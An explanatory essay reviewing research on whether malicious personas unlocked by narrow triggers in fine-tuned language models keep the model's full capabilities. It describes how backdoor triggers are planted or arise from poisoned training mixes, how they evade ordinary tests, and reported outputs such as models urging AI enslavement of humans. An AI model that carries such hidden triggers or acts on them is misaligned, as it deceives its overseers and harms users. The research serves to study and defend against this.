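# Whether personas activated by narrow triggers inherit a language model's full capabilities

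## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a single network that can write in many voices, and the prompt helps determine which one it uses. Most people encounter only the polite helper behind products such as ChatGPT. But a fairly small amount of extra training can also give a model a malicious character that appears only when the prompt contains a narrow cue. Researchers have studied how to produce and suppress such characters, which is a separate question from how capable they are compared with the helper.

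Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe a clear case. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 90 questions with answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler (the favourite composer is Wagner), mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions included the same odd formatting instruction, to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. After this training, the model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When the prompt included the formatting instruction, it answered in keeping with Hitler and was also malicious on questions unrelated to his life. The change was only partial. With the instruction present, the trained models gave Hitler's name as their own in 31% of samples, and 11% of their answers to a standard set of open questions were harmful. A test of the malicious character may therefore measure the ordinary one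 much of the time.

Suppose someone asks this character to fix a broken Python program. The network can probably do it, though the historical Hitler could not have. Is the character limited by what the network can do or by what Hitler could do?

### Networks, characters and cues

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, and the result is a base model. Predicting text well requires other abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution, which the network needs the method of long multiplication to continue correctly. To continue a forum argument or a scene from a novel, the network has to represent who is talking, what they want and what they believe. Marks and colleagues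 call these simulated characters personas, and compare the network to an author who must keep track of everyone in the story.

A persona is a consistent set of traits, beliefs, aims and abilities that the model portrays in its text. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reserves "character" for the disposition stored in the network and "persona" for what appears in the text, while Marks and colleagues use both words for the same thing.

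Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Most of the material is dialogue between a user and a character labelled "Assistant", and developers adjust the network until the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and harmless. The network then portrays the Assistant unless the prompt calls for another character.

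The Assistant is one character that the network writes, and the same stored numbers (the network's parameters) produce the text whichever character is speaking. The Hitler character therefore comes from the same network as the Assistant. No character can be more capable than the network behind it. Marks and colleagues make this point about the Assistant, whose performance can fall short of its intentions when the network lacks the ability. But the network might write a character less capable than itself, as a good author can write a fool, so whether a character has all of the network's capabilities remains open.

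A trigger is any feature of the prompt that makes the model portray a different persona. Some triggers are planted deliberately, as when Su and colleagues trained models on 500 examples in which a cue such as the word "SUDO" came before an innocent question and the answer was malicious, and on 500 in which the cue was missing and the answer was benign. Other triggers arise by accident from the training data. For example, a model that had learned poisonous fish recipes gave harmful answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

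### Emergent misalignment

The surprising result that ninety answers about one man's life can produce general malice follows a related finding from early 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. Without being trained to, it also sometimes answered harmless questions unrelated to programming by declaring that AIs should enslave humans, giving dangerous advice or praising Nazi ideology. Across eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of its answers were misaligned, against 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Training on secure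 code had no such effect. Training on the same insecure code also had no such effect on the standard questions if the user in the examples had asked for it, say for teaching, although Dubiński and colleagues later found some misalignment in GPT-4.1 models of this kind when the prompt resembled the training data. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples causes the misalignment, more than the code itself. They call the result emergent misalignment, and they could also confine it to prompts that contained a particular trigger.

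A natural explanation is that the network may be generalising to a type of person, since someone who secretly puts security holes in a stranger's code probably behaves badly in other ways too. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) supports this reading. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for ten ways to get money quickly and listed "Rob a bank" first. A reasoning model given comparable training sometimes described itself in its working notes as a "bad boy persona".

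It is still an open question why narrow training has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for them. The paper also reports that the usual misalignment score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. A model that gives terrible medical advice might be portraying a poisoner, or the fine-tuning might have made it worse at medicine.

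### Capability and propensity

An accountant who keeps honest books for twenty years and then starts stealing from her employer has not forgotten double-entry bookkeeping. If anything, her skill makes the theft hard to find. An examiner who graded her falsified books as a test paper would fail her and so underestimate her ability.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes propensity as what a model tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. This definition implies that a misaligned character has some capabilities to misuse, but not how many.

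*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and propensities as the ones it tends to display in real deployment. This distinction works well enough for a whole model but is awkward for a triggered persona, because the prompt that gets the best work out of the network may also bring the Assistant back. A tester who prompts a malicious persona to try hard therefore has to check that the persona is still active.

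The distinction has a mathematical form. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of test-taking, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance of success changes with ability around that difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it always rises with ability.

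Propensities don't behave like this, because a test-taker can have too much of one as well as too little. An extremely reckless investor does badly and so does a paralysed one. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a band of acceptable propensity, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and multiply two logistic curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the propensity, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The chance of success is high inside the band and falls on both sides. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

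Their example is a system that likes the colour red and has to pick the pot with more money in it. A slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly if the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, but it takes a strong liking if the blue pot holds $200. The system is able to compare the amounts in both cases. To measure such propensities, they wrote questions easy enough that a failure would reflect the propensity and not a lack of ability. They found that capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone.

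This matters for a malicious character because a tester sees only right and wrong answers. Models trained on insecure code do worse than the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. Dubiński and colleagues cite an accuracy of 47.4% after this training. The score alone doesn't show whether the model is ignorant of the answers or has taken on a character that knows them and prefers to lie.

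The accountant example is also slightly loaded because she is the same person before and after. Su and colleagues take roughly this view of emergent misalignment, treating it as a shift in disposition that leaves ability mostly unchanged. But a trigger might be more like replacing her with a stranger who has her files and password but may not have her training.

### Three separate questions

The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for AI systems to escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. If a triggered persona has the model's full capabilities, the model's good behaviour in most contexts does not limit the harm it could do in the others. Any loss of capability in the persona would provide some protection.

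"Fully able" covers several things, including knowledge, and the evidence on them comes from different kinds of test. The network behind the Hitler character has learned a great deal about the decades since 1945, all of which a faithful portrayal would leave out. Testers can use factual questions to check whether the character's answers stop at 1945, provided they allow for lying. A character defined only by malice, like the ones Su and colleagues trained, has no birth date and no obvious reason to be ignorant of anything, so results for historical figures may not apply to it.

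It also matters whether the test prompts contained the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes was as accurate on TruthfulQA as the original, but they ran that test without any mention of fish or the sea. The result is therefore evidence about the Assistant persona in the retrained model, and very little evidence about the persona that the trigger activates.

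Skill is the ability to carry through a proof, a long calculation or a repair to a large program. A character might know every relevant fact and still lack skill, because working carelessly is part of the portrayal. Skills may also fail to transfer because much of a modern model's ability at hard tasks comes from post-training, where the character doing the work was nearly always the Assistant. It is an empirical question whether such skills belong to the network as a whole or are somehow tied to that one character.

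Last, a character could have all the knowledge and skill but use them poorly. The usual misalignment rates count nasty answers, even those that take little skill to produce, such as a suggestion to rob a bank. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour they found as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and caution that their evaluations may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. The crooked accountant is dangerous because she wants the money and can keep two sets of books consistent for years while she takes it. To show that a triggered character is dangerous in the same way, an experiment would have to give it something to gain and enough steps to pursue it, then test whether it uses the network's abilities to do so.

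## How one network produces many characters, and what that predicts about their abilities

Early language models often contradicted themselves. They learned from millions of authors who disagree with one another, so they had no obvious reason to settle on a consistent view. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) accepted this about the network as a whole, but pointed out that a single document usually has one author, with one set of beliefs and a purpose in writing. To predict how the document continues, the network has to infer what sort of author wrote the beginning.

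Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the credulous third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author and wasn't labeled with the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, then had it write new ones. About 31% of the new articles fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and the rest fitted only the credulous type. A simple readout of the network's internal state halfway through an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. That is close to the best possible accuracy if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, because a credulous author will draw the first five statements from the same set one time in sixteen.

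Andreas could also make the network write as a chosen type of author. When he set its internal state to the average for the first type, 89% of the output fitted that type. The network had learned the second set of statements just as well, but it mostly left them out when writing as someone who didn't believe them.

A version of GPT-3 did something similar with physics. Andreas gave it a story in which Pat, a physicist, watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber, and the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the bowling ball to land first, then added that this is incorrect and explained why. So the network could produce the correct physics even while writing a character who got it wrong. Andreas concludes that beliefs belong to the individual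 agents in the text, and that we shouldn't expect the network as a whole to believe or disbelieve any given proposition.

Changing who seems to be answering can greatly change a model's test scores. Andreas reviews an experiment by the TruthfulQA team, whose test measures whether models repeat common human falsehoods. Models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary introduction, 58% with one that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20% with one full of conspiracy theories. None of the introductions contained information about the test questions, so the difference came from who seemed to be answering. Even with the Professor Smith introduction, 42% of answers were wrong. Perhaps the network hadn't learned those answers, or perhaps its output still partly reflected another character. The models were also much weaker than today's.

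### Simulators and the persona selection model

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes the simulator, the network together with the procedure that draws words from it, from the simulacra, the characters that appear when it runs. The paper credits these terms to janus, a pseudonymous writer whose essay "Simulators" appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2022. In this picture, a better simulator doesn't necessarily produce more able characters. A good predictor of chess games has to predict both a beginner's blunders and a grandmaster's moves, and better prediction makes the blunders more realistic.

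Shanahan and colleagues claim that the simulator has at least the sum of the capacities of all the simulacra it can produce. This implies that a network that can produce a brilliant chemist character and a brilliant lawyer character has both sets of abilities somewhere, but not that the lawyer can do chemistry.

They also argue that the network maintains a spread of possible characters, which narrows as the text rules some of them out, rather than committing to one at the start of a conversation. Their analogy is a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up and asks for the answer, then has the model generate its reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same clues, because it never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues confine their discussion to base models, and warn that the distinction between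 simulator and simulacra may start to break down after reinforcement learning.

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues applies this idea to assistants. Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the character called "Assistant" might be like. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about that character. Hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's answer gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can shift it further. Marks and colleagues argue that some jailbreaks work because a prompt showing the Assistant complying with dozens of forbidden requests is overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

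One complaint about this account is that it explains results only after they are known. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the same theory could also have explained the result if training on insecure code had made models clumsy instead of malicious. A test with good behaviour is somewhat more convincing. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model that had learned only to be helpful, using safety examples from two categories, harassment and illegal activity. The resulting models were also safer in categories that the experimenters had filtered out of the training data. When the examples reflected consequentialist ethics, the model came to agree more with consequentialist beliefs than with deontological ones, as one would expect if it had learned a character and not only a list of forbidden topics. But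 the personas differed a good deal in how widely they generalised, and the basic theory doesn't predict which should generalise more.

### The mixture formula

Andreas's encyclopedia is a mixture model: each article comes from one author, drawn from a population of authors. The same structure carries over to characters:

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(c|x) · P(y|x,c)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible reply and c is a character. The left side, P(y|x), is the chance that the model replies with y. On the right, P(c|x) is the weight of character c as the speaker, given the prompt, and P(y|x,c) is the chance that this character would reply with y. The sum runs over every character the network can write.

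Probability theory makes this true of any way of sorting speakers into types. Whether networks compute something like it is a separate claim, and there is some direct evidence that they do for the weights on each type. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes giving a model a growing list of first-person statements that one of three personas would make. For each persona, the experimenters averaged the network's internal state after 128 statements, then expressed the state at earlier points as a blend of the three averages. As statements accumulated, the correct persona's share of the blend rose, ending at 0.96 on average.

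A trigger changes P(c|x), the probability of each character c given the prompt x. The word "SUDO" or an odd formatting instruction shifts probability from the Assistant to another character without changing the network's parameters, and those same parameters compute P(y|x,c), the probability of a response y, for every character. This is probably the best general reason to expect a triggered persona to be capable. The network still has whatever it uses to find a bug in a program, and the Assistant would have used it if the prompt had lacked the trigger. But this reasoning covers only the effect of the trigger itself. The fine-tuning that planted the trigger did change the parameters, and it could have damaged every character's performance.

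The formula also shows how much a partial switch can hide. Suppose the Assistant answers 90% of a test correctly, the same model scores 80% when the trigger is present, and the malicious persona turns up in only 30% of the triggered answers. Then

0.80 = 0.30 × p + 0.70 × 0.90,

which gives the persona an accuracy p of about 57%. A ten-point drop for the model is a 33-point drop for the persona. The 30% is realistic, being close to the rate at which the triggered models of Dubiński and colleagues called themselves Hitler.

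The character c includes abilities as well as manners and motives. Many people in novels, for example, are mainly characterized by being bad at something. For a character who can't do algebra, P(y|x,c) puts most of its weight on wrong answers to algebra problems. The network may even need a good grasp of algebra to produce the mistakes such a person would really make.

### Three predictions about ability

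Marks and colleagues consider three explanations for why a character in a story might say that water boils at 50°C. First, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong. Second, the author may believe it too, or be unable to write the character any better. Third, the line may not be an attempt to portray the character at all (the digits might carry a coded message). Only the third explanation would count against their theory.

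Full inheritance is the simplest of the three rival predictions. If ability belongs to the network and c governs only a character's aims and style, then every character who tries to answer a question has the same chance of getting it right. A triggered villain should therefore score the same as the Assistant in every subject, except where it lies or doesn't try. This is somewhat plausible, because a network that learned long multiplication separately for each character would waste most of its capacity.

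The author who wants the character to be wrong suggests a different prediction, that the network matches ability to the character, up to the network's own limit. Pat the non-physicist is one example. Marks and colleagues mention another, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds, which then sometimes wrote as if it were the nineteenth century and stated that the United States has 38 states. They also point out that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because mediocre code is often the likelier continuation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes wrote in a panicked way while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. This is only a correlation, and difficult positions could have caused both.

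If a model fits a persona's abilities to the character, the persona should lose only what the character would not have known or been able to do. The Hitler persona should do badly on events after 1945 and well on the geography of Vienna, and a malicious surgeon should remain good at surgery. This does not imply that evil characters are weak in general, and stereotypes could raise or lower their abilities, since film villains tend to be brilliant, unlike internet trolls.

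If the network is like an author who can't do better, we would expect it to portray characters badly at times. Some of these errors affect every character, so changing the persona won't fix them. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model that names France as the World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. Marks and colleagues put the Assistant's odder mistakes, such as miscounting the letter R in "strawberry", in the same class.

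Others could be specific to one character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its private reasoning, told the user that the equation was incorrect, and then apologised and said that it was true. Marks and colleagues guess that the network had conflicting information about the Assistant, both that it is knowledgeable and that it answers "No" to simple arithmetic questions. They compare it to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. A persona that is partly a helpful assistant and partly a saboteur might have this problem all the time. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent such a persona will be.

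Fine-tuning might also damage a network's ability to simulate characters, tell them apart and keep them coherent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that emergent misalignment involves this damage, in addition to any shift towards darker characters. To look for it, the experimenters had models role-play a variety of personas and fill in questionnaires before fine-tuning, after harmful fine-tuning and after benign fine-tuning. This design is good for separating the two explanations, because a model that has merely switched to an incompetent character should still be able to play a competent one on request, whereas a damaged model should play all characters worse.

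The choice of character matters for the test as well. Suppose the network can answer 90% of some set of medical questions, and compare two personas:

| Persona | Full inheritance | Ability suits the character | Faulty portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious modern doctor | 90% | 90% | Below 90% |
| Honest doctor from 1850, who would know 40% | 90% | About 40% | Unpredictable, with errors that don't fit 1850 |

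Full inheritance and suited ability both predict 90% for the malicious doctor, so distinguishing them requires a character who ought to be ignorant. Most work on emergent misalignment uses characters like the doctor, or characters whose abilities nobody has specified. A high score for one of these characters is good evidence against faulty portrayal but does little to distinguish the other two predictions. Different predictions can also be right in different areas. For example, a persona's factual knowledge might stop at 1945 while its arithmetic remains as good as the Assistant's.

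### Fools and skilled villains

If ability can be part of the character, it matters which character the bad training examples call up. We can use Bayes' rule to work this out. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the network assigns 97% of the weight to a competent, honest Assistant who gives bad answers 2% of the time, 2% to an incompetent one who gives them 50% of the time, and 1% to a skilled, malicious one who gives them 90% of the time. The training data then show the Assistant giving two bad answers.

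For each character, multiply the starting weight by the chance of a bad answer, once for each answer:

- competent and honest: 0.97 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00039
- incompetent: 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.00500
- malicious and skilled: 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.00810

Dividing each by the total, 0.01349, gives the new weights:

| Character | At the start | After one bad answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 97% | 51% | 3% |
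| Incompetent | 2% | 26% | 37% |
| Malicious and skilled | 1% | 23% | 60% |

Two examples nearly eliminate a character who began with 97% of the weight. (The numbers are invented, and real training is much less efficient.) The model now has a 73% chance of giving another bad answer, and someone who saw only that answer would have trouble telling whether a fool or a villain had produced it. The difference matters for ability, because the villain has kept all of the honest Assistant's skill and the fool hasn't.

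Other details in the examples determine whether the incompetent or the malicious character is more likely. If the answers are computer programs and the second one also fails to run, which happens with 60% of the incompetent character's programs and 5% of everyone else's, the weights become 88% incompetent and 12% malicious. If that program instead runs perfectly apart from its security hole, they become 20% incompetent and 76% malicious. How consistently the answers are bad also matters. With the chances above, each bad answer multiplies the odds of malicious over incompetent by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so after ten bad answers in a row the malicious character is favored by nearly 180 to 1. But if the incompetent character also gave bad answers 90% of the time, bad answers alone would leave the odds where they started, at 2 to 1 in favor of the incompetent character.

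This probably explains why insecure code tends to produce malice. Marks and colleagues' list of the characters that such training makes more likely includes people who are malicious, subversive or sarcastic, but not people who are just bad at programming. The security holes in Betley and colleagues' data were also more consistent than carelessness would produce. The calculation also accounts for the harmless version of the experiment, where the user asked for insecure code. An honest assistant would nearly always comply with such a request. If it did so 95% of the time, the honest character would have over 97% of the weight after two insecure programs.

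Bad medical advice is less clear, since both incompetent and malicious doctors give it. Experimenters testing whether misaligned personas are capable should therefore check how skilful the wrong answers in the training data seem, because answers that seem incompetent could lower the persona's ability for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

### Whether training really works like evidence

Marks and colleagues discuss the literal version of this idea, that fine-tuning conditions the network's predictions on new evidence, and judge it somewhat too strong. How far off it is matters because exact conditioning would change only how likely each character is, not how it answers. A skilled villain who was rare before fine-tuning would become common without losing any skill, and fine-tuning could never cause a faulty portrayal. In practice, fine-tuning adjusts parameters that all the characters share,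 so it can change both how likely a character is and how it answers.

Interpretability research gives one reason for doubt. Marks and colleagues cite comparisons of networks before and after post-training, which find that most internal features carry over but a small fraction, under 1% in one study, are new. Many of the new ones relate to behaviour such as refusing requests. Something beyond reweighting is going on, although nobody has a good way to say how much it matters. (Whether post-training also adds new skills is a dispute of its own.)

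The results in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) fit the persona account less well. Much as that account would suggest, fine-tuning four open-weight models on misaligned data strengthened internal features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features tied to the Assistant's identity. Directly strengthening single features made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers. But fine-tuning on human-written documents relevant to these features did not reliably produce misalignment. Misalignment did appear when the same content was turned into synthetic instruction-response pairs.

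The persona account can explain part of this, because a nasty reply in a dialogue is evidence about the Assistant, while a stranger's nasty document is evidence about the stranger. But Vetter and colleagues suggest that phrasing typical of a language model may also play an important role, and it is harder to see why wording should count as evidence of bad character when the content is the same. So the Bayesian calculation is a reasonable guide to the direction of a change, but I would not trust it to predict the size.

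### Where the ability resides

So far we have assumed that the network has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues treat this as an open question and describe a range of views about how much of an AI's goal-directed behaviour comes from its characters. They define these views in terms of goals, so we can only infer what the views imply about abilities.

The "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is at one end of the range. In this view, the network is an agent with alien goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. The abilities would then belong to the agent, and a persona's test score would show only what the agent chose to display. A foolish persona would offer no protection, since the agent could drop it whenever that served its goals. Shanahan and colleagues reject this view for base models, which they think have no true voice underneath and are "role-play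 all the way down". Marks and colleagues also find it at odds with experience so far. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued as though the request were a line in a programming file, as a base model might. A hidden agent would presumably have done something that served its goals.

At the other end, the network is like an operating system. It runs characters without favouring any, and all the goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters. This suggests that characters share general abilities, just as every program on a computer can use the same processor, and that a character is less capable only if its description calls for it or the system has a fault. But Marks and colleagues also imagine the operating system as containing "persona submodules" that simulate characters and drive all agentic behaviour. If some skills are in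 the Assistant's submodule and not in the shared part, another character might lack them.

On the router view, which lies between these, the network acquires a fairly simple mechanism during post-training that picks which persona to use, and this mechanism can serve a goal that none of the personas has. It might switch personas whenever the user seems bored, which keeps people talking even if no persona cares about that. A planted trigger looks a lot like a router with one rule, which is to switch personas when the trigger appears.

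Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can write both Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob for those questions. The network contains the answer in both cases, but Alice hides it, while Bob would fail even if he tried his best. If the network switches to Bob, the user gets a false impression of what information the system has, although no character has lied.

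Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence settles which view is right, and one of their experiments is hard to reconcile with the purest form of the operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says they will ask a question about dice if a coin lands heads, or ask for a program to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations of the experiment, it consistently favoured the task the Assistant prefers, whereas its base model was usually close to even.

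A neutral simulator should not favor either outcome of a coin toss. If the network writes a user's coin toss so that it lands the way the Assistant would prefer, supporters of the shoggoth view can argue that the network has adopted the Assistant's preferences as its own. Supporters of the operating system view can attribute the bias to "persona leakage", meaning that post-training has strengthened the Assistant's traits in everything the network writes, including other characters. If preferences can leak this way, competence might too, and a triggered persona would then be more capable than its description suggests.

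## How a narrow trigger brings out a different character

A model can acquire a trigger because someone trains it to respond to one, or because the bad examples in its training data happen to share a feature. In both cases, the network has to learn from the data which character to write and when.

### Planting a trigger deliberately

Su and colleagues planted triggers for three characters in two assistants with public parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One character was evil, one was sycophantic and flattered the user, and one was "hallucinating" and confidently made things up. GPT-5 wrote each character's answers to everyday questions.

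In one of these questions, a user's ankle hurts after cold showers. The triggered version has "persona:evil" in front of the question, followed by gloating about chronic pain and a suggestion to let the problem get worse. The training data also includes the same question without the trigger, followed by sensible advice. None of the answers mentions the trigger.

The network learns a switch because of the pairing. Half the answers are malicious and half are benign, and nothing in the question indicates which kind will follow. A network that ignored the trigger would have to treat the two characters as equally likely, which adds one bit of prediction loss per answer (the information in a fair coin toss). Being evil all the time would be worse, because half the answers are benign. Using the trigger removes the added loss, and training pushes the parameters towards better predictions.

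To measure the result, Su and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate how strongly each answer expressed a trait, from 0 to 100. The judge spreads its probability over several ratings, so they took the average:

score = Σ s·p(s) / Σ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability that the judge assigns to the rating s. If the judge assigns 60% to a rating of 80 and 40% to a rating of 90, the score is 84.

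For all three characters in both models, the trigger sharply raised the score for the trained character, while the scores for the other traits stayed low. Without the trigger, the trait scores stayed near baseline. If fine-tuning had damaged the network, the evil model might also have made more things up, so the low scores on other traits suggest a change of character. However, a judge looking for confident fabrication could miss ordinary mistakes.

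A trigger like "persona:evil" also describes the character it calls up, so a model might respond to it partly by following an instruction. "SUDO", which on many computers gives a user administrator powers, is a cleaner test because it doesn't describe a character. The score measures attitude rather than knowledge, so an answer could be extremely evil and still get the circulation of the blood wrong. Su and colleagues tested general knowledge only in always-on models.

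### Triggers that nobody planted

Dubiński and colleagues simulated a developer's training data that contains some bad examples among many good ones. They collected 3,000 dangerous fish and seafood recipes, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves, and 3,000 ordinary recipes without fish. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix in which 20% of the recipes were the dangerous fish ones, and asked it eight open questions, each in an ordinary version and a version about fish or the sea.

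The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when it had to choose guests for a seafood dinner party. These questions weren't about recipes, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish. GPT-4.1, however, also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, even when only 10% of its recipes were poisonous.

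The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure programs from the original emergent misalignment experiment with ordinary helpful conversations. Their trigger was a system prompt, an instruction given before the conversation, that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the trigger, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. At 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the trigger, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix up to 90% insecure code.

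A small share of good conversations was enough to make a model look almost entirely normal. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces prediction error in two ways, by changing the model's behaviour everywhere and by tying behaviour to a context. In the mixed data, requests for code always get insecure answers and ordinary conversations always get good ones, so once a network tells them apart, changing its behaviour everywhere would do little to reduce the error. This would also explain why GPT-4o's triggered rate barely depends on the mix, because the coding examples are all bad however much good conversation the developer adds. GPT-4.1's rate rose more, so dilution probably has some effect on the triggered behaviour too.

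The trigger can look harmless. After Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad computer-security advice into DeepSeek-V3.1's training data, adding "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to a question brought out misaligned answers. In the GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code meant for teaching, a prompt that mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose raised the misalignment rate from near zero to 7.1%.

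Developers might instead try to repair a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on good examples, but a narrow trigger can still bring out some misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the research paper behind OpenAI's account of the "bad boy persona", Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repaired a GPT-4o that had become misaligned from insecure code. After they fine-tuned it on about 120 secure programs, its misalignment score fell to 0.1% on questions that were not designed to resemble the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with up to 10,000 good conversations. GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code-like format, about ten times as often as without it.

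That is only about one answer in 240, and most of those answers were to two of the eight questions. The hazard may be small, but if the persona appears this rarely, even a total loss of knowledge would lower the model's test score by less than half a percentage point, too little to reveal the loss. This assumes that the persona is present only when an answer is misaligned, which may be far from true.

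### Triggers that never appeared in training

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows how far apart the two rates can be. They reused the ninety answers that fit Hitler's biography, this time with inoculation prompting. In this method, the developer adds to the training prompts a sentence that accounts for the unwanted behaviour, in the hope that the network will associate the behaviour with that sentence and not with the Assistant. The sentence here was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

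Training with the sentence suppressed the Hitler persona in nine of ten models, at least when the sentence was absent from the prompt. Most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, even when the prompt contained the original formatting trigger, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without the sentence. When the experimenters put the sentence back alongside the formatting trigger, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Two instructions that had not appeared in training also brought the persona back in some models. One was "When roleplaying, be funny!" and the other was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", even though it tells the model to do the opposite. The results were erratic, and with the instruction to be funny, some models never named Hitler while others did so 90% of the time.

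Shared words can't fully explain when the persona appears. When the training sentence instead asked for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the persona appeared for some paraphrases in quite different words, but not for the same sentence without "20th-century". A trigger can apparently generalise by its wording or by its meaning, and it's hard to predict which.

Even when the models nearly always called themselves Hitler, only 13% of their answers to the standard open questions were misaligned. The persona may have been active most of the time but had nothing harmful to say to, for example, a bored user. Or the models may have learned the name only superficially, with the Assistant persona writing most of the other answers. If the first explanation is right, counting harmful answers badly underestimates how often the persona is active. It would be better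 to test for the persona separately, for example by asking questions about its identity throughout the test.

The Hitler dataset comes from Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), whose *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* also describes triggers that a model works out for itself. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. They call this an inductive backdoor because the training had taught the model neither the murderous goals nor the trigger.

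An inductive backdoor is modest but direct evidence that a triggered character can draw on the network's general knowledge. The fine-tuning examples didn't describe the villain, so his goals must have come from what the network had already learned about the films. But the network needs knowledge about any character it portrays, so this doesn't show whether the villain can also use knowledge unrelated to the role.

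That question is harder to answer when the character is from the past. The model trained on archaic bird names gave 38 as the number of American states. We can't determine from that one wrong answer whether it had lost access to the modern number or left it out because a Victorian wouldn't know it.

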